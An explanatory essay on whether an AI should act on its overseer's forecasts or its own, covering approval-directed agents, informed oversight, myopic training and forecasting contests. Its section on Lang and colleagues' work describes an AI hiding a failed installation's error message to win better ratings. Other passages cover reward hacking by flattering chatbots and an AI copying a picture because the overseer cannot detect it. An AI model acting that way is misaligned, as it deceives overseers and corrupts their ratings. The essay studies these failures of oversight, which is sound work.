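# Whose forecast of consequences an AI relies on: the overseer's or its own

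## What approval targets and outcome-preference targets ask of an AI

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed at least two standards for how an AI acting on people's behalf should choose its actions. It can take the action that a human overseer would rate highest, or the action that will bring about the outcomes people prefer. Both standards involve predicting outcomes, since a sensible overseer rates an action by the outcomes he expects from it. But an AI that seeks the overseer's approval relies on the overseer's predictions, while an AI that seeks the outcomes themselves relies on its own.

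Suppose an AI driving a delivery van comes to an old bridge and can either cross it or take a detour that takes an hour longer. A safe crossing is worth 1, the detour 0.9, and a collapse with the van on the bridge −100. If the chance of a collapse is 1%, crossing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 on average, so the van should take the detour. If an engineer then inspects the bridge and puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the average rises to about 0.99 and the van should cross. Changing the values can also reverse the choice. If the van is cheap and carries nobody, so that a collapse counts as only −5, crossing at the 1% risk is worth 0.94, which is more than the detour.

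Choosing an action requires both a forecast and a valuation. A *forecast* is a prediction of what an action will lead to, apart from how good that would be. A *valuation* is a judgment of how good an outcome is, apart from how likely it is. An engineer may correctly predict whether a bridge will hold a van without knowing how much the hour saved by crossing matters to the van's owner. A *world model* is whatever a person or an AI uses to make forecasts, such as an engineer's training or the patterns stored in a neural network.

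### The outcome-preference target

An AI with an *outcome-preference target* takes the action it expects to lead to the outcomes people prefer. In symbols, it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\sum_o P_{\text{AI}}(o \mid a)\, V(o),$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}(o \mid a)$ is the probability the AI gives to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $V(o)$ is its best estimate of how much people value that outcome. People supply the valuation, or at least the evidence for it. The AI supplies the forecast.

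Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the rule of maximising the expected value of an outcome back to Antoine Arnauld in 1662. AI research adopted it as a definition of intelligence, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell objects that outside puzzles and games nobody can write the objective down completely and correctly. He keeps the rule but takes the values from people. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. He formalises this as an "assistance game", in which a human knows the payoffs and a robot does not, though the robot's job is to maximise them. The robot begins with a probability distribution over what the human might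 want and revises it as the two interact. The human's behaviour gives the robot information about the human's values, $V$, but the robot still works out for itself what its actions will lead to.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) states the same target as a general thesis about alignment: an AI aligned to one person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and an AI aligned to several people should act to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregated preferences.

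How far ahead such an AI looks depends on which preferences it learns. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. Its subgoals over months and years may be quite different from those the person would have chosen. At the narrow end, the AI learns, for example, that the person wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that. It still forecasts whether a given email will secure the appointment, but relies on the person's forecast of whether the appointment is a good idea. The ambitious end is the clearest case of an outcome-preference target, since there the AI forecasts all the way to the outcomes people ultimately care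 about.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

An *overseer* is the person or group, possibly with AI assistance, whose judgment sets the AI's target. An AI with an *approval target* takes the action it expects the overseer to rate highest. Christiano proposed the idea in a December 2014 essay, reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He offered it as an alternative to what he called goal-directed machines, which he thought most of his colleagues took for granted.

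In the essay, an AI called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh himself rarely or never rates actions. In one version, Arthur has a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each available action $a$, Arthur asks the system how good Hugh would say $a$ is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. In a harder version, Arthur has no such system and must learn to predict the ratings from examples that Hugh occasionally enters.

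Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can have help that would be too slow or too expensive in practice. Christiano lists powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of thought and even hindsight. Hugh can also consider very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next. The overseer's judgment is therefore much better than Hugh's first reaction, though how much better depends on how the designers specify the rating process.

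None of this says how Hugh should arrive at his number, and Christiano takes up the question separately. If Hugh expects better consequences from action $a$ than from action $b$, he should give $a$ the higher rating. It is this instruction that brings the overseer's forecast in. A Hugh who follows it does the van calculation himself, with his own probabilities and his own values, so his rating rises and falls with

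$$\sum_o P_{\text{Hugh}}(o \mid a)\, V_{\text{Hugh}}(o).$$

Arthur receives or predicts Hugh's final rating, so it does not have to separate Hugh's beliefs about the world from his wishes. For example, Hugh might give a low rating to crossing a bridge because he fears the bridge is weak or because he cares a great deal about the van.

Christiano uses a bridge himself to show that the instruction needs some care. Arthur thinks the bridge will collapse with 1% probability, and it also thinks that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. Suppose Hugh's habit is to give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Then Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off, and it drives across, because the severity of a collapse has dropped out of the ratings altogether. Christiano offers two repairs and would probably use both. Hugh can reserve high ratings for actions that were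 best given what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing earns a 1 only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he can make the ratings reflect how good and bad the outcomes are, with a very low rating for a crossing that ends in the river and a small penalty for excessive caution. With the values from the van example, the second repair brings the expected rating for crossing down to −0.01 against 0.9 for the detour. (Those numbers fall outside Christiano's scale from 0 to 1, but squeezing them onto it leaves their order unchanged.)

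An approval-directed AI still has to make predictions, but it predicts the overseer's rating. Arthur's 1% estimate about the bridge affects Arthur's choice only as evidence of how Hugh would rate crossing. If Arthur had known that Hugh wrongly believed the bridge was condemned, the correct prediction would have been a low rating for crossing, whatever Arthur's own sensors showed. An *informed overseer* knows everything the AI knows that is relevant to an action, and so would have those sensor readings too.

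Christiano concedes on Arbital that predicting ratings may be harder than predicting events in one respect, because there are far fewer records of whether a particular user approved of an action than of what followed from it. He regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem. For a small decision inside a program, he points out, a programmer can label some examples with the option she prefers and train a model to predict how she would label the rest.

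In a later post, also on Arbital, Christiano used the label "act-based agents" for approval-directed agents, imitation learners (which do what the user would tell them to do), and narrow value learners, such as those that book appointments. All three focus on the user's short-term, instrumental preferences. They also "only have as much foresight as the user", a drawback that Christiano thinks is part of what makes them robust.

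He admits in the same post that he cannot say exactly what separates act-based agents from the traditional kind, and his chess example shows why the line is hard to draw. A chess player whose program is choosing a move might have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (not losing the bishop), the result of the game, what a win would do for the research team's reputation, or living a fulfilling life. A player who judges the move has already done all the forecasting of what it leads to, up to the fulfilling life. If the player judges only lives, the program has to do that forecasting. Approval targets and outcome-preference targets are best thought of as the ends of this range.

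### Where information about consequences comes from

Information about an action's consequences can come from three sources: observed results, when it is possible to wait for them, the overseer's forecast, and the AI's forecast. For the bridge, these would be a record of what happened to vans that crossed it, Hugh's opinion of its condition, and Arthur's calculation from the load and the age of the steel. One source can draw on another. Hugh's opinion may rest on old accident records, or on an explanation from Arthur that Hugh has accepted.

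The distinction matters when people give an AI feedback. *Foresight feedback* is given before the rater sees the consequences, so it rests on the rater's forecast of them. *Hindsight feedback* is given after the rater has seen the consequences or a simulation of them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer who rates the chat as soon as it ends judges the purchase by what he believes about the product at that point, while one who rates it after using the product knows whether it did what he needed.

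Their definitions differ only in whose forecast they use. The human's foresight value is the user's utility averaged over the states of the world that the human believes possible after the conversation. The hindsight value averages the same utility over the states that the AI's world model considers possible. The hindsight is therefore usually simulated. A language model predicts what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator judges the predicted result.

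By contrast, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, build a training method on the overseer's forecast alone. The overseer's rating, which they call "non-myopic approval", estimates how much an action improves the prospects for everything that follows. A companion post, also titled *MONA*, traces the term to Christiano's proposals. It allows the evaluator to consult a prediction market, listen to the AI's reasons or commission thousands of hours of research, but not to check what happens when the AI carries out the action. This is stricter than Christiano's original, which also allowed the overseer, Hugh, to use hindsight. If Hugh had watched the van cross, he would be reporting a result, with little left to forecast.

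### Training and the moment of decision

An action's results can be observed only after the AI acts. In training, the AI can still learn from them by trying an action thousands of times, but this means it can learn from one source of information and act on another.

In reinforcement learning, the AI acts, a reward follows, and the training process adjusts the AI so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards as well as its own. If the rewards from step $i$ onwards are $r_i, r_{i+1}, r_{i+2}$ and so on, training aims to make

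$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. A move that looked pointless when the AI made it gains credit if it led to a win. In *myopic training*, each action is reinforced only by its own immediate rating, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. Any foresight that training rewards must then come from the rating itself, and this is why Farquhar and colleagues add the overseer's approval to the immediate reward. Their concern is *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward by behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot that learns to tell users what they want to hear is a familiar case.

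Suppose an AI learned to drive vans from observed results alone, with a reward for each parcel that arrived and a penalty for each van lost. When it reaches a bridge it has never seen, it has no observed result for that bridge, so it must act on its own forecast, based on the bridges in its training. That forecast need not be explicit. Christiano notes in the Arbital essay that a system may act on a simple heuristic that it learned because the heuristic served the goal, without thinking about the goal at the time. The driving AI might only have learned to slow down and turn back at rusty girders. The forecast is then implicit in that tendency, and it can be wrong about a new bridge just as an explicit calculation can.

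An AI that learned from an overseer's ratings is in a similar position, except that it brings to the new bridge a sense of what the overseer would have approved of. Christiano warns in the same essay that an agent which earned the highest ratings throughout its tests may still pursue something other than approval afterwards, much as humans do not reliably pursue reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it. Knowing a system's training signal therefore does not establish its target, which has to be inferred from its behaviour or its internals.

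### How developers train language models today

Developers of large language models use both ratings and checks of results. The established method for using ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's responses, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model serves much the same purpose as Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating. As Liang and colleagues observe, RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions, which makes it foresight feedback. Human or AI preferences are still used to train frontier models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the model's training texts.

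Developers can do without a rater for mathematics and programming. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by running the model's programs against test cases from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only on rule-based rewards, solved problems but mixed languages in its answers, so the company finished the main model by training it on examples and preferences.

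Most of what people ask of a language model has no such check, and AI judges have taken over part of the rating for these requests. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe an arrangement now common for medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes both practices. Easy-to-verify tasks get rule-based checks or test cases. For the rest, the company dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, and had the language model itself judge responses against rubrics, with only a small set of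 human annotations.

The automatic checks measure observed results, but only those very close to the action. A test case shows that a program returned the right output for certain inputs, but does not measure what happens to the business that installs it. A rubric covers even less of what follows the action. The judge of a medical answer sees the question, the response and a criterion, and the patient's later health does not enter the score. The answer's consequences can affect the reward only through the forecasts of whoever wrote the criteria and of the AI that applies them.

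## When the two targets choose the same action and when they differ

Suppose an AI runs a reservoir and has to decide whether to release water before a storm. Releasing loses water worth 10. Holding loses nothing if the storm is light, but a heavy storm would flood the town below, a loss of 100. If the chance of a heavy storm is $p$, holding loses $100p$ on average, so releasing is better whenever $p$ is above 10%. Suppose all the available evidence puts the chance at 25%. Holding then loses 25 on average, so the AI should release.

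Whether it does so depends on its target and on who has the better forecast.

### The two rules as formulas

Let $R(a)$ be the overseer's rating of action $a$, which is the value he expects from it given his own probabilities and his own valuation. The AI may not know this rating in advance. An AI with an approval target therefore takes the action with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}\big[R(a)\big],$$

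which is the AI's expectation of the overseer's expected value. Under an outcome-preference target, the quantity to maximise is still $\sum_o P_{\text{AI}}(o \mid a)\, V(o)$, with the AI's own probabilities and the valuation it has learned from people.

For the reservoir, the values are losses written as negative numbers. An overseer who puts the chance of a heavy storm at 20% rates holding at −20 and releasing at −10.

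### Why an informed overseer makes the two targets agree

The two rules lead to the same action when three conditions hold. First, the overseer is informed. Second, the AI and the overseer have a common prior, meaning they started from the same probabilities and have revised them correctly, so any difference between their forecasts comes from what each has learned. Third, the AI has learned the overseer's valuation correctly.

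Write $U(a)$ for the value of whatever action $a$ would in fact lead to, and $I$ for everything the AI knows. An informed overseer knows $I$ and perhaps something more. Let $k$ stand for the various things he might know in addition, and $q_k$ for the probability the AI gives to each. If the extra knowledge is $k$, his rating is the expected value of $U(a)$ given both $I$ and $k$. The AI's expectation of the rating is then

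$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}\big[R(a)\big] = \sum_k q_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(a) \mid I, k\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a) \mid I\big].$$

The last step uses the law of iterated expectations. If you divide a set of possibilities into groups and average each group, then the average of those results, weighted by each group's probability, equals the average of the whole set. An AI with an outcome-preference target maximises the right-hand side. Every action has the same score under both rules, so the AI picks the same action under either one, apart from ties.

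For example, suppose the AI puts the chance of a heavy storm at 30% and knows that the overseer has also seen a barometer. It thinks the barometer is equally likely to have moved his estimate to 55% or to 5%. The expected rating for holding is 0.5 × (−55) + 0.5 × (−5) = −30, the same as the AI would have calculated from its own forecast. The argument also works if the AI is unsure what people value, because $k$ can include facts about the overseer's wishes.

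Christiano makes the same point informally, saying that if the overseer is better informed than the AI about what is good, then from the AI's position, estimating the overseer's estimate is equivalent to estimating what is actually good.

Both targets can choose the same action even when a better option is available. In the barometer example, the AI releases under either target and loses 10. If it waited for the overseer to decide, he would release at 55% and hold at 5%, for an average loss of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for an AI that can act, shut itself off or wait for a human's permission. They show that at least one optimal arrangement has the AI always wait if its observations add nothing to the human's, and at least one has it never wait if the human's observations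 add nothing to its own. Their proof assumes that the AI and the human want the same outcome and that waiting itself causes no loss.

Being informed is also not enough if the overseer reasons badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats these as separate requirements in its principle of informed oversight. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always endorsed those outputs correctly. Since this is very ambitious, the paper applies the standard to only one output at a time. The human's feedback on that output should be as good as if he understood all the AI's reasons for producing it.

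### Three disagreements about the reservoir

In each case below, the AI predicts the overseer's ratings correctly, and the true chance of a heavy storm is 25%. In case C, releasing water also floods some farms, which adds 30 to its cost. The overseer counts this, but the AI's learned valuation leaves it out.

| Case | Overseer's forecast | AI's forecast | Choice under approval target | Choice under outcome-preference target | True expected loss from holding | True loss from releasing | Target with the worse result |
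|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | Hold | Release | 25 | 10 | Approval, by 15 |
| B | 30% | 2% | Release | Hold | 25 | 10 | Outcome-preference, by 15 |
| C | 5% | 30% | Hold | Release | 25 | 40 | Outcome-preference, by 15 |

Case A could arise if the AI reads rain gauges upstream that the overseer has never seen. He expects holding to lose 5, so he prefers it to a certain loss of 10. The AI knows that holding is the worse choice but holds anyway, because he would rate holding highest. The overseer is uninformed, so showing him the gauge readings or persuading him to accept the AI's 30% would correct the choice.

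In case B the overseer may know everything the AI knows. Perhaps both have seen a gauge that reads zero, but only the overseer has realised that a fallen branch is covering it. If the AI reasoned well and knew that a well-informed person put the chance at 30%, it would wonder what he had noticed and raise its own forecast. If it stays at 2%, it has either made a mistake in reasoning or begun from a different starting point. Giving the overseer more information would not help, because his forecast is already good.

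In case C the AI has the better forecast but makes the worse choice. It compares an expected loss of 30 from holding with a loss of 10 from releasing, but the loss from releasing is 40 once the farms are counted. Even with a forecast of exactly 25%, the AI would still release. The overseer's forecast of 5% is far too low, but it leads to the right choice because, with the farms counted, holding is right for any chance below 40%, including the true chance of 25%.

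The size of a disagreement therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will change the action. With no farms to consider, an overseer who forecasts 12% and an AI that forecasts 90% would both release, but they would choose differently if their forecasts were 9% and 11%.

### Knowledge only the AI has

The overseer in case A makes one mistake about one storm, but if an AI learns from many ratings by people who see less than it does, the training can favour actions that those people tend to misjudge.

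Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for RLHF. In their model the AI sees a whole sequence of events $s$, while the human sees only some observations $O(s)$. The human forms a belief $B$ about what happened and judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief. If $G$ is the true value of a sequence, then standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, trains towards the policy $\pi$ (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with the largest value of

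$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]\Big].$$

The inner average is the human's estimate and the outer average is taken over what actually happens, so this is close to an approval target. The true objective would be the average of $G(s)$.

Consider an AI that installs software for a user. The installation fails, and the AI can either leave the error message on the screen or redirect it so that nobody sees it. A user who sees no error may conclude that the installation worked and therefore give the AI a better rating. An AI whose goal was to get the software installed, and which had detected the failure, would gain nothing by hiding the error.

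Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". They also describe "overjustification", in which an AI does worse at its actual task in order to make a good impression, for instance by removing a doubt that the human had no reason to hold. They prove that, when events fully determine the observations, a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not truly best must show at least one of the two.

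Lang and colleagues also find that $J_{\text{obs}}$ can equal the true objective even when the human doesn't see everything. This happens if he knows exactly which policy the AI follows, knows how the world works, and reasons perfectly. He could even rate correctly without observing anything, by working out how well the policy does on average. An overseer of the reservoir who knew that the AI releases water whenever a gauge passes a certain mark could evaluate that rule without reading the gauge. They consider such complete knowledge of the policy unrealistic.

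When each party knows something the other does not, relying on either forecast alone may be a mistake. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that has written a program to delete some files. The program works on only one version of the user's operating system, the old or the new. Only the AI knows which version the program is for, and only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely. Running a program that matches the system is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. A program for the new version crashes the old system, which is worth −5, while a program for the old version fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0.

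If the AI always leaves the decision to the user, the best average result is 1. If the AI always decides, the average is 0.5. The best arrangement is for the AI to run old-style programs at once and to ask before running new-style ones, which averages 1.75. The AI then acts alone where a mistake would do little harm and uses the user's knowledge where a mistake would crash her computer.

### Information that comes from the AI's own search

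An overseer who is cleverer than the AI and has access to the same records is not automatically informed, as Christiano's example of a copied picture shows. Someone asks an AI for an original picture, and the AI makes one by altering an existing picture. The AI needs to look at only one picture to do this, and it knows which one it used. The overseer would have to consider every picture there is to be sure that the result is not a copy. An overseer who sees only the finished work may rate it highly, and an AI with an approval target may copy if it foresees this.

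If the AI consulted the other picture while working, the overseer can look at a record of what it consulted. But if the AI memorised the picture during training, the evidence is in the weights of its neural network, where the overseer may be unable to find it.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, gives examples from puzzles and cryptography. In one, the AI solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer wants a part that someone could complete. He is better at Sudoku than the AI and can easily find solutions of his own, but most of them do not match the part in front of him, so he cannot tell whether it leads anywhere.

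Another example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The overseer wants outputs of the function that come from inputs beginning with 111. The AI can choose such an input and quickly calculate the output, but the overseer can't practically tell from the output alone whether the input began with 111. He knows the function as well as the AI does, but he doesn't know which input the AI chose. With unlimited computing power, he could try every input.

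An overseer could respond by giving low ratings to any action he does not understand. This would rule out some bad actions, but also every good action whose merits are hard to see, such as a treatment that works for reasons nobody has discovered. There is also no clear class of fully understood actions to choose from instead, because even ordinary actions have some consequences nobody thought of.

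Fortunately, the overseer does not need to know everything the AI knows for the two targets to agree. According to jessicat, it is enough for his rating to be an "efficient" estimate relative to the AI. Roughly, this means that the AI cannot predict how the rating will be wrong. In the notation used for the proof, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - U(a) \mid I\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

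The two targets can choose the same action even when the overseer's ratings contain large errors, as long as the errors look like noise to the AI. The ratings can also be off by a fixed amount, because an overseer who rates every action 5 points too low leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Christiano sets a similar standard for reward functions, which he thinks need only capture people's preferences as far as the AI can tell.

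An informed overseer who shares the AI's prior and values outcomes correctly automatically meets this condition. The overseer who judges the copied picture does not, because the AI knows that his rating is too high and why.

### Whether the weaker party sets the limit

Christiano accepts that relying on approval can limit performance. He writes on Arbital that an approval-directed AI's decisions can be no better than the minimum of the AI's ability and the overseer's, because Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. He contrasts this with an optimal chess program, which should make moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them. Suppose Arthur sees that giving up its queen wins the game twelve moves later. If Hugh sees only a lost queen, he rates the move badly and Arthur plays a weaker one.

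The reservoir example shows that this explanation is not quite right. In case A the AI holds the water because that looks better to the overseer, even though the AI's own forecast is that holding loses three times as much as releasing. In case B the AI forecasts the storm very badly but still releases the water, because it correctly predicts that the overseer wants it to. On the AI's side, the quality of decisions depends on how well it finds good options and predicts how the overseer would rate them, not on how well it predicts the weather. Christiano makes a similar distinction when discussing an AI that acts on predictions of human judgment. He argues that if the predictor is strong, a failure is either a prediction error or one that human oversight would also have produced.

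Christiano's bridge example shows what happens when Arthur cannot predict Hugh's ratings well. When those ratings reflect the values of the van example, Arthur takes the detour. Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold, so if Arthur's 1% estimate of a collapse is right, Hugh would cross 99 times in 100 and take the detour once, for an average of 0.999. Arthur gets 0.9 because it cannot predict which of the two ratings Hugh would give. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes situations Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person even when Arthur correctly knows what he wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

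The result can also be worse than either of them would achieve alone. When Hugh gives all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur crosses, for an average value of −0.01, although its own forecast favoured the detour. The minimum of the two abilities is at most an upper limit on the result, and a careless rating method can push the result well below it.

Even as an upper limit, it depends on what counts as the overseer's ability. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human chess games on Lichess. Each network was trained only on games by players up to a certain rating, then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their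 simplified model, a network that chose each move as often as the humans did could not beat the best player it learned from. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, and because weak players blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of the blunders.

These networks imitated moves and did not predict ratings, but an AI that takes the action with the highest expected rating benefits similarly from averaging. If Hugh misjudges a position when he is tired, Arthur can average over the ratings Hugh would give on good and bad days. The relevant measure of Hugh's ability is then the accuracy of his average rating, which may be higher than that of a typical single rating.

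Averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share. If everyone who might oversee the reservoir mistakenly puts the chance of a heavy storm at 5%, their average is also 5%. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of variety in the training games.

The overseer can also include an AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that combining human and AI fact-checking ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. The minimum then applies to the combined overseer, which may be more accurate than the human or the AI.

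Christiano hopes to raise the limit mainly by giving Hugh hypothetical help and having him rate small decisions, such as which lines a chess program should explore. Hugh may not see the win twelve moves after the queen sacrifice, but he can see that a check deserves another look, and after enough such decisions the program may find the win. Christiano argues that if Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh hypothetically thinks hard about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh and may make decisions too subtle for him to understand. Arthur could also help Hugh design a better overseer, or serve as the overseer of a more powerful successor. Still, one of Christiano's main concerns is whether approval-directed agents can be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and he describes himself as "cautiously optimistic".

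Chess suits this approach because Hugh can see the whole board and lacks only the time and skill to analyse it. At the reservoir, he lacks the readings from the upstream gauges, and he cannot work them out however long he thinks about the storm.

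## Who predicts the consequences of actions more accurately

If an AI has correctly learned what people value, whether it should act on the overseer's forecasts or its own depends mostly on whose are more accurate. Researchers first debated, on theoretical grounds, whether an overseer could ever forecast well enough to train a very capable AI. Forecasting contests and experiments have since provided some data on accuracy, though most of it concerns events that the forecasters did not help cause.

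### Ngo's handicap argument

In a 2020 critique of myopic training, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that trainers handicap an AI if they rate its actions by predicted results instead of observed ones. To rate an action accurately as soon as the AI takes it, the supervisor must foresee all the mechanisms the AI is supposed to learn to use. Ngo concluded that the supervisor would have to be more intelligent than the AI, perhaps by a significant margin. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome when it occurs, and the training process works out which earlier actions contributed to it.

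Ngo's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its designers could reward it using a simple rule that checked who had won. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if its designers had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training the program to make it.

He makes the same point about an AI that sends an email. Under myopic training, the supervisor must decide right away whether the email was good. Under ordinary training, she can give it a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and then reward or penalise the AI. That later reward also counts towards the email, so she doesn't have to go back and rate it. Likewise, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

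Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the overseer could watch the whole sequence of events before rating each action separately, and that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms would hardly need changing because they don't use the rewards until a sequence ends. Ngo calls this approach "semi-myopia" and accepts that it would reduce the handicap. But it does so by replacing foresight feedback with hindsight feedback, so the overseer no longer has to forecast the reply to the email.

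Shah points out, however, that nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on a single action, so someone has to predict its long-term effects. Christiano had made a similar argument about an AI that advances basic science in the hope of better cancer treatment. Even in theory, he writes, reinforcement learning can't handle arbitrarily long delays, such as 40 years between an action and its result. The only real approach he sees is to base the reward on the overseer's expectations about the long term. He accepts that this somewhat limits the AI's competence, but he would let the AI act first so that the overseer can use the action's short-term results to predict the later ones.

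Both sides can be described with one formula. Suppose the trainers wait for $h$ steps after an action before they score it. Leaving out discounting, the score is

$$\underbrace{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_h}_{\text{observed}} \; + \; \underbrace{F_h}_{\text{forecast}},$$

where $F_h$ is a forecast of the value of everything that happens after step $h$. In Go, the trainers can wait until the game is over, so $F_h$ is zero. If they rate a move as soon as the AI makes it, $h$ is zero and the whole score is a forecast. For research that might improve cancer treatment in 40 years, nearly all the value lies in $F_h$ however patient the trainers are.

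Ngo concedes that plans spanning years or decades need some foresight under either kind of training. His argument therefore applies to effects that appear within the time trainers can wait. He suggests that a deployed AI could receive rewards for what it did a week or a month earlier, and much ordinary work has results within a month.

This leaves open who should supply $F_h$. Shah would not leave it to the AI, because he doubts that anyone yet knows how to make an AI choose by what people consider good. This reason concerns safety rather than accuracy. He also expects the overseer to have AI help, which would make it more capable than the AI in training. If so, the AI could still find strategies that surprise people, as long as the overseer could have found them too.

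Ngo expects almost all training on observed results to take place in simulation, where actions are easy to try. But a simulator is also a world model. If it incorrectly models how customers respond to late deliveries, an AI trained in it will learn from results that would never have happened in reality. So outside games, training on observed rather than predicted results often means relying on the simulator's forecast instead of the overseer's.

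### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in four games out of five. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals would hardly ever do in that position. One commentator thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from human games to predict strong players' moves, and it put the chance that such a player would choose move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway because a search through possible continuations, together with a second network that estimated who would win, favoured it. In effect, the program acted on its forecast of the result rather than its prediction of human choices. If it had been limited to moves that experts would approve of at first sight, it would probably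 have played something else.

The 1 in 10,000 figure, though, measures how likely a human was to choose the move, not how they would rate it after seeing it. Fan Hui, a professional who had worked with DeepMind, was puzzled at first and then called the move beautiful. With the time and help Christiano allows him, Hugh might have approved of it too. Move 37 is therefore better evidence against quick ratings than against the slow, hypothetical ones Christiano has in mind.

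Go is also an unusually favourable case for learning from results. The rules determine exactly who has won, and nothing outside the board matters. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games against itself, and losing a practice game does no harm. An AI that runs a reservoir has none of these advantages. It sees few heavy storms, its simulator is only approximate, a flood does real harm, and people may disagree about how bad the damage to the farms was.

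### Contests between AI systems and expert forecasters

In most forecasting contests, the entrants give probabilities for events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - a_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

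The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. At one stage the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated that lead with about a year of AI progress and extrapolated that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

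The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports no significant evidence that the best AI system was less accurate than the superforecasters (p = 0.41). That system, from a company called Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests can't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

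ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on them in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

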